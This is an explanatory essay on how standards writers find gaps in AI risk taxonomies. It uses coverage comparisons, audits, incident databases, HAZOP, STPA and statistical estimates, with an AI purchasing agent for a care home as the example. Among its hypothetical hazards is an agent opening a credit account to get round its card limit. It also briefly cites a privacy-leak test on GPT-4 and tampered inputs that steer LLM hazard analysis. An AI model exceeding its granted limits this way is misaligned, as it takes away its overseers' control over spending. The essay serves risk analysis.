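| Most common | Share of frameworks | Rarest | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | AI welfare and rights | 3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | Multi-agent risks | 7% |
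| Compromise of privacy | 56% | Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | Competitive dynamics | 21% |

Low coverage isn't always a fault. One of the frameworks that cover a single subdomain is a report on multi-agent risks, which wouldn't be expected to cover toxic content. Covering only 8 of 24 subdomains is more worrying in a general standard such as the banks', because a company may treat the standard's list of risks as complete.

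### How the counts can mislead

Coverage looks better when it is measured against broad categories. NIST's profile covers all seven of the repository's domains but only 42% of its subdomains. The average framework covers two thirds of the domains, while the typical one covers a third of the subdomains. The crosswalk by Galdon Clavell and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it marks another framework as a strong match for one of their categories if a single subcategory matches closely, even if the others don't match at all.

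Frameworks also copy one another, as ethics guidelines do. The repository includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2021 and 2022 papers cover 13 subdomains each, and the 2023 paper covers the same ones as the 2022 paper plus two more. All three are among the 12 frameworks that cover unequal performance across groups, and counting them as one would lower that subdomain's share from 16% to 14%. That effect is small, but other documents in the repository overlap too, such as AIR 2024, which compiles policies. The 24 subdomains also grew out of Weidinger's 2022 list, so any framework that follows that list has an advantage in measured coverage.

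How often frameworks mention a risk doesn't show how important it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts rated the same 24 risks, over a five-year horizon according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. Even assuming that people take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks, the experts gave five of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes:

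| Risk | Share of frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 44% |
| Power centralization | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% |

These subdomains don't include discrimination, the most common one, and only two of them, weapons and cyberattacks, appear in more than half of the frameworks. The coders found neither power centralization nor dangerous capabilities in the NIST, TC260 or IBM documents.

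The experts put all 24 risks above 5%, and those percentages are hard to take literally. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. People also tend to give a problem more weight when a list splits it into more headings, as they did with the car that wouldn't start. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

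### Laws and other governance documents

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and similar documents about AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 950 AGORA documents with several taxonomies, including the repository's 24 subdomains. An AI model scored each document from 1 to 3 for each subdomain. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, explains that good coverage requires clear and specific references and at least several sentences of description. This is a stricter test than the yes-or-no coding in the repository's matrix.

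According to CSET, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five AI models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are enough to rule out a poor model, but not to estimate how often the best one makes mistakes on a thousand texts as different as a city ordinance and a defence bill. A systematic validation was still under way when they published the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, an update based on the archive as of 23 March 2026. In the meantime they have relied on spot-checks.

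In the larger set of about 1,000 documents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these subdomains as the most and least covered:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralization |
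| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

One of these results is unreliable. According to a note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for anyone to conclude that documents cover it often. The model also tended to find coverage where a text merely contained language about governance. For example, a bill that sets up an oversight board contains a lot of such language but may not address what happens when oversight fails.

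This bias makes the right-hand column more credible than the left, because a model that overestimates coverage is less likely to miss coverage that exists. The same three subdomains were also the least covered in the pilot. Power centralization and environmental harm, two of the five risks that most worried the experts, are also among the least covered.

Most of the documents are American, though, and many are federal proposals that may never become law. The results describe what US lawmakers and agencies write about, and the banks' writers couldn't use them to judge another country's rules.

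### Companies' safety frameworks

Another way to look for gaps is to score whether a document covers known risks and gives reasons for leaving any out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, as part of a wider assessment, with 65 criteria, of twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The companies had published these policies after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

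They scored each criterion on this scale and then took weighted averages:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

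Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For identifying risks, the median was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest at 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk. Only Google DeepMind covered all four in the reference set: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and AI that automates machine-learning research.

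OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on classifying known risks, with 63% and 43%. Neither figure is a value on the scoring scale, so each is probably the average of one score for coverage and another for justifying exclusions. Scores of 75% and 50% would give OpenAI's result, and 75% and 10% would give Google DeepMind's. If so, the two companies did equally well on coverage, and OpenAI scored higher overall because it justified its exclusions better.

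Most companies were weaker at explaining why they excluded risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 (an AI company from Abu Dhabi) scored above 10%. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as being plausible, severe and measurable, but didn't explain which criterion each excluded risk failed. Readers therefore can't check whether the companies applied their criteria consistently. The EU's list of systemic risks has the same problem.

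Cohere said it left out nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves because research on how likely these are is still methodologically immature. This seems a poor reason for ignoring a possible catastrophe, since evidence about rare disasters is always thin, but critics can argue with it. Cohere still scored no more than 10% for its reasons. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about some scores, and this could be one of them.

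None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Amazon and G42 hinted that their testing might find some, but no company described a process for finding them.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a careful company with a short policy can score below a careless one with a detailed policy. The benchmark is also demanding because it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would still reach only 54%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score in February 2026.

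### Whether auditors can use such a long list

Practitioners mainly criticize the MIT repository for being too broad for audits. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that it has far too many entries for somebody planning an audit, and that it keeps each source's wording, so the same risk can appear several times under different names. They also object that it puts different kinds of thing side by side, such as "dataset bias", which is a way for harm to arise, "discriminatory outcomes", which is the harm, and a lack of diversity among developers, which may be a root cause.

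The banks' auditor would notice all three. With 1,725 entries, they would spend weeks removing duplicates before testing anything. They might then treat "dataset bias" and "discriminatory outcomes" as separate risks and run nearly the same test on the chatbot twice.

Eticas's taxonomy has 70 subcategories, of which a typical audit uses ten to thirty. Eticas splits a risk if it needs two different test methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how a risk becomes a test using published results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers gave the model an email address and then tried to make it reveal the address. It did so in 0% of trials when they just asked, in 51% after they showed it one example of such a leak, and in 84% after three examples. An auditor who knew only the heading "privacy" might have passed the model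 after just asking for the address.

The repository's researchers recommend using its 24 subdomains, rather than all 1,725 entries, as a checklist for design reviews. This solves the problem of length, but the subdomains are imprecise. "Exposure to toxic content", for example, covers both profanity and child sexual abuse material, which call for different tests and very different responses.

Breadth is more useful earlier. Galdon Clavell and colleagues admit that the sectors and systems Eticas has audited shaped its taxonomy. Although Eticas has audited more than fifty systems, a risk that never came up in them could easily be missing. A company that sells audits also has a reason to prefer risks it can test, and Eticas leaves out copyright partly because a system audit can't measure it. It has published only 32 of its 70 subcategories, so outsiders can't fully check the list for gaps. The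 people writing the banks' standard would do best to go through the long list once, when deciding what the standard should cover, and then give auditors a short list with a test for each entry.

### Risks that no list names

Even the long list can include only risks that somebody has already written down. In 2024 the repository had no subdomain for multi-agent risks, so a coverage matrix built from it would have had no row for them, and therefore no empty cells to show the gap. The matrix would not have helped anyone identify the risk in the example of the customer's assistant and the overdraft fee.

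Adding frameworks to the comparison doesn't necessarily help find gaps. If the next ten are by people who have read the first 74, they will probably cover the same risks. Only five frameworks cover multi-agent risks, all from 2024 or 2025, and one of them is a report entirely about those risks. That report draws on research into how AI systems behave together, which comparing lists could not have supplied.

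## Finding gaps from incidents, hazard analysis and statistics

Standards writers can find unlisted risks by studying past incidents or by working out from a system's design what could go wrong. They can also estimate how many risks they have missed. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) offer a catalogue that standards bodies may copy freely. They warn that the catalogue isn't exhaustive and that safety engineers normally combine several tools, since no single tool guarantees a complete list.

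Suppose a care home gives an AI agent a payment card and lets it order supplies for sixty residents. The agent reads the stock records, searches suppliers' websites and places orders, and the manager can cancel any order. A group of experts is writing a standard for purchasing agents like this one, using NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI as headings.

### Sorting incidents

The group can have two people each sort the same sample of events from an incident database into the headings. An event that fits under no heading suggests that one is missing. An event that fits under several may mean that headings overlap, although some incidents cause several kinds of harm.

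People sorting risks into a taxonomy need a "none" option, because risks that fit no category can otherwise end up in the wrong one. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, used a language model to sort the same risks into two taxonomies. DeepMind's has no category for failures of the AI model itself, so the risks that belonged there ended up under "representation and toxicity", which held over 62% of the total. In the MIT repository's taxonomy, which does have such a category, discrimination and toxicity accounted for 44%. Someone who saw only the DeepMind result would not have noticed the gap.

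Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether developers warn about the harms that actually happen. They collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from the Hugging Face website in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections were just the unfilled template. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with original text, from which they extracted 2,863 distinct risks. They then compared what developers wrote with 967 risks from the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports:

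| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The remaining two categories, discrimination and failures of AI systems, made up 81% of what developers mentioned and 51% of incidents.

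The clearest gap is malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents, but a group that consulted only developers might have written little about criminals who send fake invoices to purchasing agents.

The percentages need some care, though. The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions of warnings, including copies, so a sentence that thousands of people copied from one popular card counts thousands of times. Journalists also choose what to report, so a fake video of a congressman makes the news but an agent that overpays for gloves doesn't. The percentages also count each event equally, regardless of how much damage it did.

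In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used incidents both to build a taxonomy and to test it. The incidents came from AIAAIC, a public database that then held more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Its managers were struggling to run it with the old categories, partly because generative AI had brought new harms. More than 25 volunteers drafted a new version from the incidents, earlier taxonomies and human rights charters. Between February and April 2024 they sorted 39 incidents over nine rounds, making more than 1,000 annotations, and rewrote definitions where they disagreed. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, such as physical, reputational and environmental, divided into 69 specific harms.

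This is a good procedure, but 39 incidents is a small number. If they were a random sample, the chance of missing a harm that occurs in 1% of incidents would be about 68% (0.99³⁹). The testers also all belonged to the working group, so nobody knows yet how well outsiders would apply the definitions. Another round of testing would have plenty of material, since the database now holds more than 2,200 incidents (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*).

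Sorting incidents cannot reveal a harm that hasn't happened, and, as with the delivery robots, a record without disasters is little evidence that rare ones won't occur. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators mark a harm as "potential", but only if a reported incident made it seem likely. They deliberately limited their taxonomy to near-term risks and documented harms, so the absence of a catastrophe from it is no evidence that one won't happen.

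Slow harms are also easy to miss. If the care home's staff gradually forget how to judge what residents need, no single event occurs for a reporter to cover. Rao and colleagues therefore defend researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking, even though such harm accounts for few incidents. Companies also have little reason to publicise their own failures.

### Guidewords

Hazard analysis starts from a description of the system, so it can be done before anyone has been hurt. One of the best-known methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the process industries have used since the 1970s. A team divides the system into parts called nodes and identifies the attributes of each, such as the quantity in an order. It then combines each attribute with a short list of guidewords. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) lists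 the most common as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". Each combination describes a possible deviation, and the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

For the node "place an order", the group might get these results:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent places no order | Residents run out of liquid food |
| More | It orders 1,000 boxes of gloves, not 10 | The home can't pay its other bills |
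| Part of | It orders feeding tubes without connectors | Nurses can't use the tubes |
| As well as | It sends a resident's diagnosis with the order | The supplier learns private medical facts |
| Other than | It orders latex gloves, not latex-free ones | A resident has an allergic reaction |

The words prompt people to consider possibilities they would otherwise miss. For example, few people would think to ask what an agent might send *as well as* an order.

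The number of questions grows quickly. Six nodes with four attributes each and seven guidewords give 168 combinations. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this growth and of poor results when the guideword list is too long or too short. It also concludes that success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together.

A more basic limit is that HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. If the manager tells the agent to order sedatives to keep residents quiet, and the agent orders the right number, there is no departure from the design for HAZOP to find. HAZOP also works less well when nobody can say precisely what the system is meant to do, which is often the case with a general-purpose model.

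### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, targets accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, they moved with their engines off, and they all had to be towed ashore. Checking the cars and the ferry separately would have found no faults.

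STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that people want to avoid. Doshi, Hong and colleagues adapted this step to AI agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) by listing everyone the system affects, asking what each of them values and turning each value into a loss. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting because of a clinic appointment and tells the user's colleagues what the appointment is for. For the care home, the group might list the losses as harm to residents' health, loss of their privacy and loss of the home's money.

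Next, the analysts draw who controls what. Here the manager instructs the agent, the agent sends orders to suppliers, and stock records and invoices come back as feedback. The analysts then go through each instruction, or control action, and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways:

| How the order is unsafe | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A nurse forgot to record the last boxes of liquid food, so the agent doesn't reorder | Health |
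| The agent gives it | During a shortage, the agent buys six months' supply of a drug | None of the three |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before checking that a new supplier exists | Money |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A standing order continues after a resident has moved out | Money |

In an intermediate step, the full method also links each unsafe action to a hazard, a system state that can lead to a loss.

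The drug purchase harms none of the people the group had considered, because the patients who go without the drug live elsewhere. STPA can partly correct such omissions, because Leveson and Thomas advise analysts who find an unsafe action with no matching hazard to check whether a hazard is missing. The group would therefore add harm to people outside the home and then go back over the earlier steps.

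They also call the four categories "provably complete". The categories do cover every form an unsafe action can take, but somebody still has to think of the circumstances, such as a shortage. In the handbook, they report that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison. Leveson invented STPA, so the handbook is not a neutral source. A good HAZOP team might well have found the drug shortage by using the guide word "more".

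Two competent teams can get different results from the same method. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. They expected other analysts with the same sources to draw a different control structure and find different hazards, so they presented their findings as one defensible version. They think this would be true of any use of the method, because it still relies on analysts' judgments, though it lets others inspect them.

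Language models can do some of the hazard analysis, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that this makes it practical for more developers. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found hazards in the tools themselves, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a set of rules that changes between runs.

### What the seven characteristics leave over

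STPA treats people as controllers too, so the group can ask the same four questions about the manager's instructions to the agent. It can then sort everything it has found into NIST's characteristics:

| Scenario | Best-fitting characteristic |
|---|---|
| The agent orders 1,000 boxes instead of 10 | Valid and reliable |
| It orders latex gloves for an allergic resident | Safe |
| It pays a fake supplier | Secure and resilient |
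| It sends a diagnosis with an order | Privacy-enhanced |
| It overlooks residents who need halal food | Fair, with bias managed |
| Nobody can find out why it changed supplier | Explainable and interpretable |
| Nobody knows who must answer for a bad order | Accountable and transparent |
| It buys up a scarce drug | None, or "safe" on a generous reading |
| The manager uses it to order sedatives | None clearly |
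| Agents from two homes bid up the price of gloves | None |
| It opens a credit account to get round the card's limit | None clearly |

Each of the seven headings covers at least one scenario, but four scenarios fit under none of them. The sedatives scenario involves misuse. The credit account scenario involves the kind of uninstructed action that US agencies now ask AI developers to prepare for. In one of the other two, the harm falls on outsiders, and in the other it comes from two systems that each behave sensibly.

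The leftovers all arise because NIST's headings describe good properties of one system, and a system can have all of them while someone misuses it or while many copies of it cause trouble together. The group could add a heading for effects on people outside the organisation and another for misuse. It would also need to decide where an agent's uninstructed actions belong, perhaps by widening "valid and reliable" to include staying within limits.

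### Knowing when to stop

Every new scenario could lead to another heading, so the group needs a rule for when the taxonomy is finished. The most widely used rules come from a method that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann published in 2013. Researchers using it first decide what the taxonomy is for, then alternate between grouping real cases and reasoning about which categories ought to exist. After each round they check a set of ending conditions. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) is a recent use of the method in AI.

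The objective conditions require, in short, that:

- the researchers have examined every case or a representative sample
- the last round added, merged or split no categories or bases of division, and merged or split no cases
- every category contains at least one case
- no category, basis of division or combination of categories appears twice

Within each basis of division, the categories must also cover every case without overlapping. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, robust (it separates cases that differ in important ways), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

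The rule against empty categories is dangerous for a risk taxonomy if the cases are past incidents, because it would remove the category for any kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The group should apply the rule to possible scenarios as well, so that one credible scenario is enough to keep a category. Requiring each case to fit only one category can also be a poor fit. Abercrombie and colleagues let one incident count under several harms, because a single event can injure someone and ruin their reputation.

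*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers apply the method unevenly. By one count, only 77 of 160 published taxonomies made their ending conditions clear.

### Whether two people sort alike

A taxonomy can meet all these conditions and still confuse its users. To test for this, the group can give two people the same incidents and compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

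κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people decide which of 100 incidents belong under a new heading, "misuse". Both say yes to 2 incidents and no to 90, and each says yes to 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of the incidents, but because each says yes only 6% of the time, chance alone would give an agreement of 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The definition needs work, because they agree on only two of the ten incidents that either person considers misuse.

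Abercrombie and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two people. They calculated it for each incident, which helped them find the definitions that caused disputes. Rao and colleagues found a typical dispute when they compared their language model's sorting with the MIT repository's. One entry describes an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators didn't intend. The repository listed it under failures of AI systems, while the model put it under malicious use. Both choices are reasonable because the boundary between the two categories is unclear.

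High agreement doesn't mean that a taxonomy is complete. Two people who put every incident under "other" agree perfectly.

### Estimating how many risks are missing

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Public health researchers use the method too, for example in *No one data source captures all*, a study of maternal deaths in Indonesia that official reports had missed.

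The standards group could set up two teams that list the risks of purchasing agents without talking to each other. Say team A lists 40 risks, team B lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Team B found 20 of team A's 40 risks, or half. If it also found half of all the risks, its 30 are half of the total, so the total is 60:

N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about ten are missing. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 50 to 70 risks in total, so the teams may have missed anywhere from none to about twenty.

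The calculation also rests on assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four, none of which holds well for lists of AI risks: the total number of cases doesn't change, the researchers can reliably match cases between lists, the lists are independent, and every case is equally likely to appear on a given list.

The most obvious problem is that the two teams may not work independently. Suppose there are 60 risks, but both teams begin by reading the MIT repository. They still list 40 and 30, but now 27 appear on both lists, so the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 27, or about 44. Having found 43 risks between them, the teams conclude that they have missed one, when they have missed 17. If both teams copied the same list, the estimate would equal the number of risks on that list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology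 of infectious diseases* describes the same effect in hospital records and recommends using at least three sources, which allow researchers to check for dependence.

Even if the teams share no sources, the estimate can still be too low because some risks are easier to think of than others. Suppose that 30 of the 60 risks are obvious, with a 90% chance of appearing on each team's list, and 30 are obscure, with a 10% chance. Each team would list about 30 risks, and about 25 would appear on both lists. The estimated total would be about 37, well below the true total of 60. A low estimate of missing risks is therefore only weak evidence that few are missing, but a high estimate is a fairly clear sign that the teams should keep looking.

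Poor matching has the opposite effect. If team A writes "fake invoices" and team B writes "fraud by suppliers", someone has to decide whether these are the same risk. Missing five of the twenty matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80. The estimate also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes an attempt to estimate how many articles a medical literature search had missed. One model gave 82 and another gave 127.

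There may be no fixed total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) found no reason to doubt that undiscovered security flaws are practically unlimited, and recommended investing in fast repairs and resilient systems. Risks are probably unlimited in the same way, since anyone can split "fraud" into ever finer kinds. An estimate of 60 risks makes sense only at an agreed level of detail, and it goes out of date when the system changes. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that its forecasts have this second problem for software that developers rewrite quickly.

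*STADS* (2018), a study of automated software testing, uses a simpler statistic that does not require estimating the total. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will find something new is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If the group sorts 200 incidents and eight kinds of harm appear only once each, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 8/200, or 4%. The group can use this estimate to decide whether to read more reports, but it applies only to incidents from the same kind of source.

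The group could test its own skill directly by planting known risks. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes capture–recapture experiments in which professionals inspected four software documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. An organiser could likewise describe an invented purchasing agent with 20 known risks and count how many the group finds.

### Asking experts about rare disasters

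There may be no incidents to sort or frequencies to count for the rarest and worst risks. Carlucci and colleagues gave up on calculating the probability of a catastrophic loss of control over AI because such a loss has never happened and there is no established way to break it into steps that analysts can quantify. For these risks, the group has to rely on expert judgment, which it should collect in a structured way.

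In a common procedure, each expert first privately writes down scenarios and estimates. The organisers circulate the answers without names, the experts discuss their reasons, and each then revises privately. The private first round helps prevent a confident or senior speaker from pulling everyone else towards one number. The organisers should also ask for scenarios before showing anyone the draft taxonomy. The mechanics shown an incomplete fault tree hardly noticed what it lacked, and AI experts may be no better.

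Experts tend to be overconfident, so the ranges they estimate are too narrow. They give too much weight to vivid or recent events, and to the first figure they hear. People who have spent their careers on a risk may also rate it higher than others would. Agreement among the experts means little if the organisers invited only their own colleagues.

Test questions can correct some of this. The organisers ask each expert for 90% ranges on twenty quantities whose true values the organisers already know. A well-calibrated expert's ranges contain about 18 of the true values. If an expert's ranges contain only ten, the organisers can give that expert's other estimates less weight. However, skill at estimating known quantities, such as last year's card fraud, may not carry over to a kind of disaster that has never happened.

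The method used to combine experts' estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance that AI purchasing agents cause a national shortage of medicines at 1 in 10,000, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1%. The geometric average, which multiplies the ten figures and takes the tenth root, is about 0.02%, fifty times lower. Neither is obviously right. The group should publish all ten figures and find out what the tenth expert knows, because one person's sound reason may reveal a gap the other nine overlooked.

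### When to revise

A standard can state in advance which findings will reopen its taxonomy. For purchasing agents, the group might choose these:

- independent reviewers place three incidents in one year under "none"
- kappa for any heading falls below 0.6
- a single incident causes a death and fits no heading
- agents gain an important new power, such as opening bank accounts

The numbers are a matter of judgment, but they make it harder to put off a revision indefinitely. The last trigger is the most useful for risks that haven't caused harm yet, because it requires a new hazard analysis before anything has gone wrong. A fixed review date is still useful in case nobody reports the incidents.

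Incident-based triggers work only if somebody collects reports from many organisations, because each care home sees only its own incidents. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and lists information sharing and an update of its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents among the areas for future work.

Frequent changes are disruptive. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law. Golpayegani and colleagues, whose vocabulary of AI risks went through seven versions of the Act between 2021 and 2024, point out that such amendments leave companies uncertain about what they must document. A standard can reduce the disruption by changing its examples more often than its headings. Abercrombie and colleagues similarly expect to make most additions to their 69 specific harms and few to the nine types.
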